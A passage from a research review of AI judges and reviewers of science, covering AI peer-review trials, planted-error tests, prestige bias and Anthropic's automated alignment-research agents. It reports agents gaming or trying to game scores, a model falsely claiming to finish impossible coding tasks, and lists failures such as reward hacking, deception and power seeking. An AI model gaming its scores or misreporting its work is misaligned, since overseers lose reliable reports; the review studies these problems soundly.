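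The models also had difficulty recognising that a study was unimportant. In its review of one article, the department noted that the results might be useful where the study took place but were unlikely to matter elsewhere. Gemini credited the same article with "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue". Langfeldt and colleagues think that models rely on authors' claims about the importance of their work, and authors rarely write that their results have little use.

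The similar results from abstracts and full texts also have more innocent explanations. Peer review had already removed many articles with poor methods, so the remaining differences may lie mostly in originality and importance, which an abstract can convey. The experts may also have based their scores partly on the abstract. The full text can help with submissions that reviewers haven't yet filtered. *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) found that the correlation between ChatGPT's and reviewers' scores for ICLR submissions rose from 0.38 to 0.46 when ChatGPT read the whole papers.

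An AI judge that reads only abstracts can give reasonable scores on average and still miss a fatal flaw that an abstract doesn't reveal. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes a test in which ChatGPT assessed the titles and abstracts of 217 articles that journals had retracted or whose claims were controversial. It didn't flag the concerns, even though it assessed each article 30 times. Few people could have found the flaws from the abstracts either, but a person might have declined to rate a study's rigour without seeing its methods.

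### What would have to hold for alignment research

The result on wording would apply to alignment proposals if they varied in complexity for reasons unrelated to their merit, and if current judges still had the older models' preference. The second condition has some support from a neighbouring field, since the AI reviewer in Zheng's study rewarded long general words in machine-learning papers. The first condition may not hold at a laboratory where one model writes every proposal in the same style, unless the laboratory also trains that model on the judge's scores.

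The particular topics won't carry over to alignment research, but a preference for certain kinds of research could. Both models favoured work on biological mechanisms over work that asked people questions. An AI judge of alignment research might similarly prefer a study of a model's internal mechanisms to a survey of how people rely on its advice. Calling this a bias would require evidence that informed researchers, or another judge, rate the two more equally. Comparing two judges on the same alignment papers would require no expert labels, but Thelwall notes that larger models seem to differ less from one another than smaller ones do. Close agreement between two of today's leading models would therefore be weak evidence that neither is biased.

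The articles had also passed peer review, and departments had chosen the ones in the wording study as their best. An automated researcher's unfiltered output would probably vary much more in quality. Wording and topic might therefore matter little when a judge discards the worst proposals, and more when it chooses among the best.

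## AI reviewers of conference papers: what they praise and what they miss

An AI reviewer that reads the whole paper should be better able to judge soundness than one that sees only the abstract. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tried such a reviewer in late 2025, giving each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones.

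### The trial at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model examined each paper in five stages, covering its story (roughly, how it sets out its problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised it and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewers.

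Authors and committee members could rate each human or AI review by marking how much they agreed with statements about it, on a scale from −2 to 2. The organisers received 5,834 responses. The AI reviews were rated better than the human ones on six of the nine criteria.

| The review… | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| identified technical errors | 0.67 better |
| raised points the reader had not considered | 0.61 better |
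| suggested improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| suggested improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| was thorough | 0.48 better |
| made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| contained technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 worse |

*Differences in average rating on eight of the nine criteria, from Biswas and colleagues.*

The comparison probably makes the AI reviews look somewhat better than they are. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and the AI reviews' advantage was larger among authors than among committee members. Authors may resent human reviews that gave them low scores, and the AI reviews gave no scores. The survey was also voluntary.

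The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly, followed by the complaint that they focused too much on minor issues. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper, so the trial provides little evidence about what would happen if AI reviewers made the decisions.

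*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment on rules for human reviewers' use of AI at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. The experiment randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned AI, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their text, but not to judge the work. Acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) and average scores were nearly identical under the two policies. However, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a forbidden use. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the rules than about AI assistance itself.

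### What AI reviewers criticise and praise

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, compared what AI and human reviewers comment on. Twelve models reviewed 898 papers from three conferences, NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Li and colleagues took five broad criteria from the guidelines of conferences and journals (novelty, technical quality, significance, clarity and reproducibility) and divided them into 19 narrower ones. Novelty, for example, includes the originality of the problem and the originality of the method. They split each review into separate points, matched each point to a criterion, and calculated a gap for strengths and weaknesses separately:

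> gap = share of a model's points on a criterion − share of human reviewers' points on it

All 12 models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to the quality of the writing than human reviewers did. The difference ranged from 5.3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash to 11.8 for GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-235B. Most models also devoted a smaller share to the paper's logical flow. Five devoted a larger share than human reviewers did to missing code or data, by 8.9 to 16.2 points.

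AI reviewers may seem reluctant to criticise writing partly because their reviews are long. Suppose a human reviewer makes eight criticisms, one of them about the writing, and a model makes the same complaint among 20 criticisms. Writing then accounts for 12.5% of the human's criticisms and 5% of the model's, a gap of −7.5 percentage points, although both complained about it once. Most of the models wrote two to three times as much as the human reviewers. The models' prompt also told them to assess reproducibility, which could have encouraged complaints about missing code.

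Even if AI reviewers really are reluctant to criticise writing, they don't necessarily give well-written papers higher scores. A model may find clumsy prose easy to read, so it might be less influenced by presentation than a person is. But unclear writing can hide a gap in an argument, and a reviewer that never objects to unclear writing may miss the gap.

Several models praised papers for posing a new problem more often than people did. The gap was 21.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 17.7 for GPT-4o mini and 9.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but close to zero for the three Gemini models. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini also praised new methods much less often than people did, with gaps of −15.8 and −14.3 points. Qwen3.5-9B had a smaller gap of −7.7 for new methods, and the other nine models were close to the human share.

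An author can make a problem sound new in one sentence of the introduction, but a reviewer has to know the old methods to recognise a new one. A model with this tendency might therefore rate the fashionable version of the sycophancy proposal too highly, because it presented a modest experiment as a response to a grand threat. This is uncertain because Li and colleagues counted comments and didn't test whether a new problem raised the score.

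For ICLR 2023, the models' scores were highest relative to human reviewers' scores in deep learning, self-supervised learning and probabilistic methods, and lowest in theory, optimisation and infrastructure. For ICLR 2025, the areas with large gaps between model and human scores included causal reasoning and neurosymbolic AI (which combines neural networks with symbolic logic), neither of which was among that year's most fashionable topics. These results show no consistent preference for popular areas, but comparing models with human reviewers could miss a preference that both share.

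For papers on AI safety and fairness, the average difference from human scores was fairly small for several models. But most models scored some of these papers about two points lower than people did and others about four points higher. The small average difference is therefore weak evidence that a model can help a laboratory choose between individual proposals.

### Authors' names and universities

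A famous university on the title page could influence a reviewer much as a fashionable topic could. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten articles from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. GPT-4o mini acted as editor and reviewer and assessed each article many times, with only the author line changing. The line gave one of 40 invented names and one of four universities, or no author. Two of the universities were prestigious (Harvard and Stanford) and two were much less so (Bridgewater State and California State, Stanislaus). The experiment produced 402,500 responses.

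The editor gave quality scores 1.0% lower, and the reviewer 0.6% lower, when the author was at a less prestigious university. A paper that would otherwise get 80 out of 100 would lose 0.8 points from the editor and 0.5 from the reviewer. The reviewer also recommended rejection 0.5 percentage points more often for these authors, compared with an overall rate of 6.7%. Naming any author lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, a larger difference than the choice of university made.

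The author's gender and race had very small effects on average. But being at a less prestigious university hurt women more than men, by 0.6% of the reviewer's score and 1.6 percentage points in the rate of recommended rejections.

These effects could be larger for ordinary submissions, because all ten articles were good enough for a selective journal and few were at risk of rejection. They could also be smaller for current models, since GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. But Howell and colleagues describe another audit in which nine models showed the same kind of bias, favouring authors from highly ranked institutions. Some biases in that audit were hard to see in the models' final ratings but showed up in the probabilities behind them, much as Lukassen and colleagues found with other cues.

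Deleting the names has no drawback when AI agents wrote the work, but it may not be enough to anonymise human research. Without internet access, GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten articles, probably because it had seen earlier versions or news coverage in training. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts to stop the model from recognising the articles.

### Planting errors in papers

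None of these comparisons shows whether an AI reviewer can recognise unsound work. Researchers can test this directly by adding a flaw to a good paper and having the AI review both versions. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) did this with 133 papers that leading AI conferences had accepted.

Dycke and Gurevych used a language model to make 391 flawed versions of papers, in which the claims no longer matched the evidence. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause. Others added an unsupported claim to a conclusion, such as a further improvement of 7% that no experiment had measured, or changed a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion. They also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, minor language errors or a different layout, because any change to a paper might alter its review.

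They compared the review of each altered paper with the review of the original in three ways: how many comments concerned soundness, what share of the review was positive, and what the overall score was. For each measure, they calculated how strongly a reviewer reacted to the flaws:

> reaction = |average change for flawed versions − average change for harmless versions| ÷ standard deviation of the changes for harmless versions

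None of the 12 AI reviewers reacted significantly on any measure. The largest reaction, averaged over the three measures, was 0.13. As a check, Dycke and Gurevych simulated a reviewer that mentioned every flaw and lowered its score, and its reaction was 1.70.

The harmless changes had almost no effect on average scores, which is mild evidence that presentation doesn't sway scores much. But they often changed the content of the reviews. Depending on the reviewer, reviews of the original and harmlessly altered versions shared only 27% to 57% of their points. With this much random variation, it would be hard to distinguish a reviewer that noticed a flaw only occasionally from one that never did.

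The planted flaws were also small. One edit changed a claim to outperform certain kinds of earlier methods into a claim to outperform "all existing models", which a human reviewer might well let pass. In the validation study, people judged about 90% of the edits harmful to a paper's soundness, but often disagreed about which ones.

A more direct measure is whether the review mentions the flaw. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers from the same dataset and counted a flaw as found only if the review listed it as a weakness. Three reviewers built on Qwen3.5-397B, a large 2026 model, found 15% to 21% of the flaws. The paper's own system, also called ProReviewer, found 27% despite using a much smaller model.

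Stronger models do considerably better on a wider range of errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints too recent for any tested model to have seen in training. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general problems such as a contradiction between the abstract and the rest of the paper. They ranged from subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term in an equation, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The models got either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions.

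| | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

*Percentage of planted errors found, from Zubeldia and colleagues.*

All these models have newer successors, so current detection rates may be higher. Detection rates depend greatly on the model and prompt. A laboratory that simply asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for a review would have missed almost nine errors in ten. Even with the long prompt, the model missed 49% of the errors in machine-learning papers and 63% of those in astrophysics papers.

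Finding more errors can mean more false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues also had the models review unaltered copies of the papers and checked every problem they raised. For most systems, fewer than 10% of these objections were clearly false, but with the long prompt, the rate on machine-learning papers was 11.5% to 22.7% for the three models in the table. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 67% of the mathematical objections to machine-learning papers were false.

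OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found only 1.7% of the errors in machine-learning papers. Its size may largely explain this, but the result shows that a model can learn to write like a conference reviewer without learning to find mistakes.

People often miss planted errors too. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. *PRISM* (2026) combined the flaws found by human and AI reviewers, and reports that the AI system Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical ones, compared with 31% for human reviews. But Reviewer2 was among the systems that failed to react to faulty reasoning in Dycke and Gurevych's test. A system can evidently find many of the problems reviewers usually raise and still have trouble with a subtle mismatch between evidence and claims.

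Several models together catch more errors than any one alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake.

For alignment research, those seven misses may matter more than the total. The sycophancy proposal was sound largely because of its last sentence, a check that the trained model still changes its answer when the user is right. Without that sentence, every remaining statement would still be true and the proposal would read just as smoothly, so a reviewer would have to think of the check unprompted. Seven errors in psychology papers are too few to show that AI reviewers generally miss omissions, but alignment researchers could easily run the same test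 on proposals with their controls removed.

### Finding a flaw and lowering the score

An AI reviewer can find a flaw and then leave it out of the review. *ProReviewer*'s system did this with some of the flaws it recorded in its working notes. The AAAI-26 system did it too when Biswas and colleagues tested it on 783 planted errors. The full system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt, but it did worst on errors about a paper's significance. Its significance stage found 53% of these errors, and only 45% appeared in the final review.

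A reviewer can also mention a flaw but barely change its score. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested this with three current Claude models on 60 recent papers. They changed up to five numbers in each paper's text to contradict its other results. In other versions, they deleted the same numbers, or removed the whole experiments section and every table. The models scored each version from 0 to 100.

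| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews quoting a wrong number, when five were wrong | 93% | 92% | 98% |
| Fall in score: one wrong number | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Fall in score: five wrong numbers | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Fall in score: five numbers deleted | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Fall in score: no experiments or tables | 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Average difference between two reviews of the same paper | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

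*From Nguyen and Bagci. A negative fall is a rise.*

The first row probably overstates how many errors the models noticed. Nguyen and Bagci counted a wrong number as quoted if it appeared anywhere in the review's summary, criticisms or questions, and a model can repeat a number in its summary without noticing that it is wrong. The small drops in score for wrong numbers may also be reasonable. When the tables are right and five numbers in the text are wrong, the authors can fix the problem in minutes, and a human reviewer might not lower the score much either.

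The scores are much harder to defend for papers that kept their claims but had their experiments removed. Haiku 5.5 scored these papers as highly as the complete versions. Opus 5.5 scored them 6.3 points lower, which is more than its random variation but very little for a paper with no results. The models may have treated the papers as incomplete files. Even so, a score that hardly changes when the evidence is removed is a poor measure of soundness.

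Such scores can still agree with conference decisions. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. None reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers chosen for talks and posters, but the human ratings had probably influenced which papers were chosen for talks. A model could predict acceptance from a paper's topic, ambition or apparent thoroughness without checking whether its evidence supports its claims. AI reviewers have often given passing scores to wholly fabricated papers, even when their reviews included doubts about them.

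The models were much better at comparing versions. In an earlier pilot, Nguyen and Bagci showed a judge the correct version of a paper beside the version with five wrong numbers. It chose the correct one in 88% to 94% of pairs, because it could find the differences and check the arithmetic. A laboratory could use this method to decide whether a revision improved a proposal. It would help less with two unrelated proposals, where a difference in the numbers doesn't mean either is wrong.

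Review scores that barely change when a paper contains errors are a particular problem when AI agents revise their own work to raise an AI reviewer's score. Nguyen and Bagci had Sonnet 5.5 revise 24 papers containing planted errors and told it to raise the review score as much as possible. Without a check on the numbers, about three errors per paper remained. When a program recalculated each number from the raw data and reported mismatches after every edit, none remained. A new Sonnet review gave both sets of papers the same average score, 27.0 out of 100.

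## Automated alignment researchers: scoring by experiment instead of by a judge

A laboratory can carry out research proposals and measure the results instead of asking a judge which proposal looks best. AI agents make this practical because they can run hundreds of small experiments cheaply. Measuring results also avoids a known weakness of AI judges, since the models that Baig and colleagues tested were poor at choosing between safety proposals. Anthropic published two studies of agents doing alignment research this way, in April and August 2026.

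### A weak teacher and a stronger student

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers use this setup to simulate people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The stronger model will repeat the weak model's mistakes if it merely copies its answers, but it may instead learn the intended task and perform better than the weak model.

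Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two replies in a chat. The teacher labelled the training examples, making some errors, and the student had to learn without seeing the correct labels. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

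> PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct labels 80%, and a student trained with a new method 75%, the PGR is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as one trained on correct labels.

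Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy could write and run code, share findings with the others, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the copies' best method reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

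The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test questions and probably overstates how well the method works. In both studies, some agents gamed the score or tried to, and the researchers excluded the runs they caught.

Each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

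Agents also succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. In early trials, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and agents that worked from this pool did much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. For example, Wen and colleagues say that estimating how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct might sound elegant but could still do worse than training a model on its own answers. A judge reading the proposals would have had little basis for assessing the ideas except how they sounded.

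### Other tasks and a production model

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on tasks where the student had to decide whether a solution to a mathematics or coding problem was correct. They could adjust the methods' settings but not the methods themselves. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Its coding score was about twice that of the best method tuned by people. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on coding worse. It relied heavily on the student's initial guesses, which were much weaker for code.

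A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, improved the results by only half a percentage point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes the method used in this trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, the trial used the method that estimates how likely each label is to be correct, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect the gain was small because Sonnet 4's own preferences didn't provide a clear enough signal, but they also warn that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

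### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96 |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it processes | 79 |
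| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39 |
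| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26 |

*Percentage of the gap to a perfect score that the agents' best method closed, from Anthropic.*

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure after four other agents had surveyed the literature. Each agent proposed a method, trained the small model with it for about 30 minutes, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, testing between 151 and 221 methods for each of nine failures and 44 for reward hacking. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on the benchmarks, and a monitoring model read their code before it ran.

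Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score for each benchmark works much like PGR:

> share of gap closed = (trained model's score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is only 40% (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1). If a method closes none of the gap on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero. Agents therefore couldn't do well by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

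For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. It closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks and 26% on sycophancy, while the best human ideas closed 10% and 12%. On deception, it did about 20% better than the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while each of the agents' figures is typically the best of about 150 noisy scores. The geometric mean made the researchers' disadvantage worse, because an idea that helped on two benchmarks but not on a third scored zero, and its author had no chance to fix it.

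Chen and colleagues also ran 30 searches that each started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so the starting idea seems to have mattered little, given how many experiments the agents could run to correct it.

### Tests the agents had not seen

Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on all ten. The improvements held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so much of the success probably depended on having several different benchmarks.

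A further check used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another scores the conversation. The agents' methods reduced the bad behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length.

Some of the benchmarks, like Petri, use an AI to score the model's answers, so the studies still relied on AI judges. These judges read what the trained model wrote and decide, for example, whether it helped with a harmful request, which is easier than predicting from a proposal whether a method will work. They could still give good scores to a model that had only learned to sound careful. Using several benchmarks with different kinds of scoring makes this less likely.

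The improvements may have made the models worse at following instructions. Anthropic's summary reports that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the check would usually have missed a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all ten were.

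Chen and colleagues also tried a task closer to the intended use. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is more encouraging than the April trial on a production model. However, Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the audit score, so the result may make the model it trained look more like the released Opus 4.8 than it is.

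### How fashion can still influence the research

Scoring by experiment removes any direct reward for good writing. Before training, each agent in the August study had to describe its method in a short paper and was told not to promote the method or claim results. A model checked that the paper matched the code, but the scoring program received only the trained model, so impressive vocabulary could not raise the score.

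Complexity didn't help much either. The agents' methods became more complex and scored higher over time, but among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score was weaker or reversed. By contrast, Kousha and Thelwall found that ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to abstracts with more complex wording.

Fashion can still influence which methods agents try. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used another popular approach. An experiment can show which of these methods works best, but not how well an untried method would have worked.

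The agents departed from the literature on two of the failures, switching to another type of training when it gave better results. The popular methods may also have been popular because they work. Removing the literature survey from a search on sycophancy lowered the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%, though this compares only one run with the survey and one without.

To see what the agents might be missing, Chen and colleagues ran two searches that accepted a method only if an AI judge considered it novel enough. The resulting methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks. On Petri audits, the novel method was much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. So for power seeking, the ordinary search had missed a method that carried over better to new situations.

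Fashion can influence the choice of problem even more strongly. Chen and colleagues chose widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show, and they required several benchmarks for each. Researchers are more likely to have built benchmarks for a popular topic. Sycophancy had enough benchmarks, so agents ran more than 200 experiments on it. If nobody has built a benchmark for how a model handles conflicting instructions from two legitimate users, agents working this way will run no experiments on that question, however important it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models.

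The choice of measure also involves judgement. PGR measures how much a small model learned from a smaller one. Somebody has to decide how far that result applies to people supervising a superhuman AI, and a more precise PGR would not settle that question.

### Fuzzy tasks and hidden errors

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that judgements like this could make automated alignment research dangerously misleading, even if no AI tries to sabotage it.

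They assume that the research will eventually have to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own aims. Measuring this directly is unsafe because it would put a possibly dangerous model in a position to do serious harm. Researchers instead use substitutes such as honesty tests, then judge how much the results reveal about the real question, which is a fuzzy task.

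Combining the results is another fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. A safety assessment that treated the papers as independent would be far too confident, even if each paper's stated uncertainty was correct.

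Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Models also make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and reviewers may have to rush because agents produce so much work.

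Bowkis and colleagues have stronger evidence that current models make errors than that the errors will stay hidden. In one test, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of attempts. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors are still fairly easy to catch.

A judge that favoured fashionable work could make the problem of shared errors worse. If it preferred papers that used a popular theory, it would tend to keep those that shared the theory's mistakes and discard those that might have exposed them. The remaining papers would look like a large and consistent body of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues list human reviewers' shared biases as one source of shared errors, and they describe choosing between research directions as another fuzzy task, though they don't discuss fashion.

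In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But in alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

### Replies from Leike and Carlsmith

Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the April study, addressed much of the same problem in *Alignment is not solved*, which he wrote about four months before the Institute's paper. He admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending a good part of the year on them. One possible reason is that the tasks it had labels for don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning.

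Leike argues that automation can go ahead anyway. Several areas already have measures, including PGR for supervision and automated audits for production models. In other areas, researchers could write a rubric, let agents work towards it, and improve it until it is hard to cheat. They could also train models on examples of good research taste and have agents repeat the most interesting experiments many times. In Leike's view, people only need to build a trustworthy model that is about as good at alignment research as they are, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They should be able to understand the model's work because they are experts in the same field.

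Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the Institute's paper, raised the problem of shared errors in a comment on the essay. Leike replied that people will still evaluate the important results for some time and can correct the shared errors they find. He also thinks that most small judgement calls in research don't matter much, and that laboratories can collect training data from alignment researchers.

Some of these remedies have the same problems as AI judges. If an AI applies the rubric, it may favour the same superficial features as other AI judges. Examples of good taste have to come from particular people, and the safety researchers in TASTE often disagreed about which proposals were better. Repeating an experiment would expose a lucky result, but not a false assumption that every repetition shared.

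The April study suggests another way for models to learn fuzzy tasks. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in general, Anthropic could use it to train models on tasks for which people can give only imperfect guidance, such as planning a research project. The methods found so far don't work that generally, since they gave mixed results on coding and no clear improvement on Sonnet 4.

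Carlsmith (2025) is also fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research, because much of it looks like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith thinks agents could do a huge amount of this work, including experiments that help people evaluate both the research and the AI systems that produce it. That could then help automate conceptual research too. Other fields will face similar problems when they automate research, so companies will have commercial reasons to solve them, although the solutions could come too late for alignment.

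Bowkis and colleagues agree that science usually corrects its mistakes when hypotheses are easy to test, but point out that this works less well in fields such as psychology. So they and Carlsmith disagree partly about how much of alignment research is easy to test. Carlsmith's view fits the August study well. Researchers can test whether a training method reduces deception on a new benchmark with an ordinary experiment, and others can check the result using the published code. It is much harder to test whether a collection of such results shows that a new model is safe, and Bowkis and colleagues expect hidden errors to matter most for that question.

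They suggest studying the problem by having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while another team tries to find the errors with AI help. The errors the second team misses would show which kinds of mistake are most likely to survive review.

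## What the cases share, where they differ and how to test a judge

None of the eight cases measured merit and fashionability separately and then compared their effects on a judge. The table lists what the main study in each case tested.

| Case | Material judged | Source of the labels | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | Conference papers | Second human committee | Consistency only | Committees disagreed on 23% |
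| TASTE | Safety proposals | Safety researchers | Agreement only | Best model agreed on 60% |
| LMCA | Critiques of arguments | Mostly one expert | Soundness, and wording by paraphrase | GPT-5 ordered about 77% of pairs correctly |
| Scientific Judge | Titles and abstracts | Citations | Topic, in part, by matching | 83% correct |
| HindSight | Research ideas | Later papers | Framing, through examples only | Correlation near zero |
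| Journal articles | Abstracts | Experts' scores | Vocabulary, by correlation | 0.33 for ChatGPT in clinical medicine |
| AI reviewers | Whole papers | Planted errors | Soundness | GPT-5.5 found 81% in machine learning |
| Automated researchers | Training methods | Benchmarks | Whether the method works | 67% of the jailbreak gap closed |

*The studies, in the order of the rows, are by Beygelzimer and colleagues, Baig and colleagues, Cooper and colleagues, Tong and colleagues, Jiang, Kousha and Thelwall, Zubeldia and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues.*

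The measures differ too much to rank the judges, but the table shows where evidence is missing. Topic is the least tested, although several studies tested soundness directly. Tong and colleagues matched papers on topic to see whether their judge had learned anything besides topic, and Thelwall found words associated with high scores, but neither had an independent measure of which papers were better.

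### Why the results seem to conflict

AI judges seem to do fairly well on arguments and little better than chance on research proposals. This is partly because some pairs are much closer than others. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with merit, and two works differ in merit by d standard deviations. If merit and scores are normally distributed, the judge picks the better work with probability

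> Φ(ρd ÷ √(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A judge with ρ = 0.6 is right 60% of the time when the works are half a standard deviation apart, and 86% of the time when they are two standard deviations apart. LMCA contains many plainly bad critiques, and its ranking error hardly counts mistakes on close pairs. The proposals in TASTE had already passed a filter that removed three in four.

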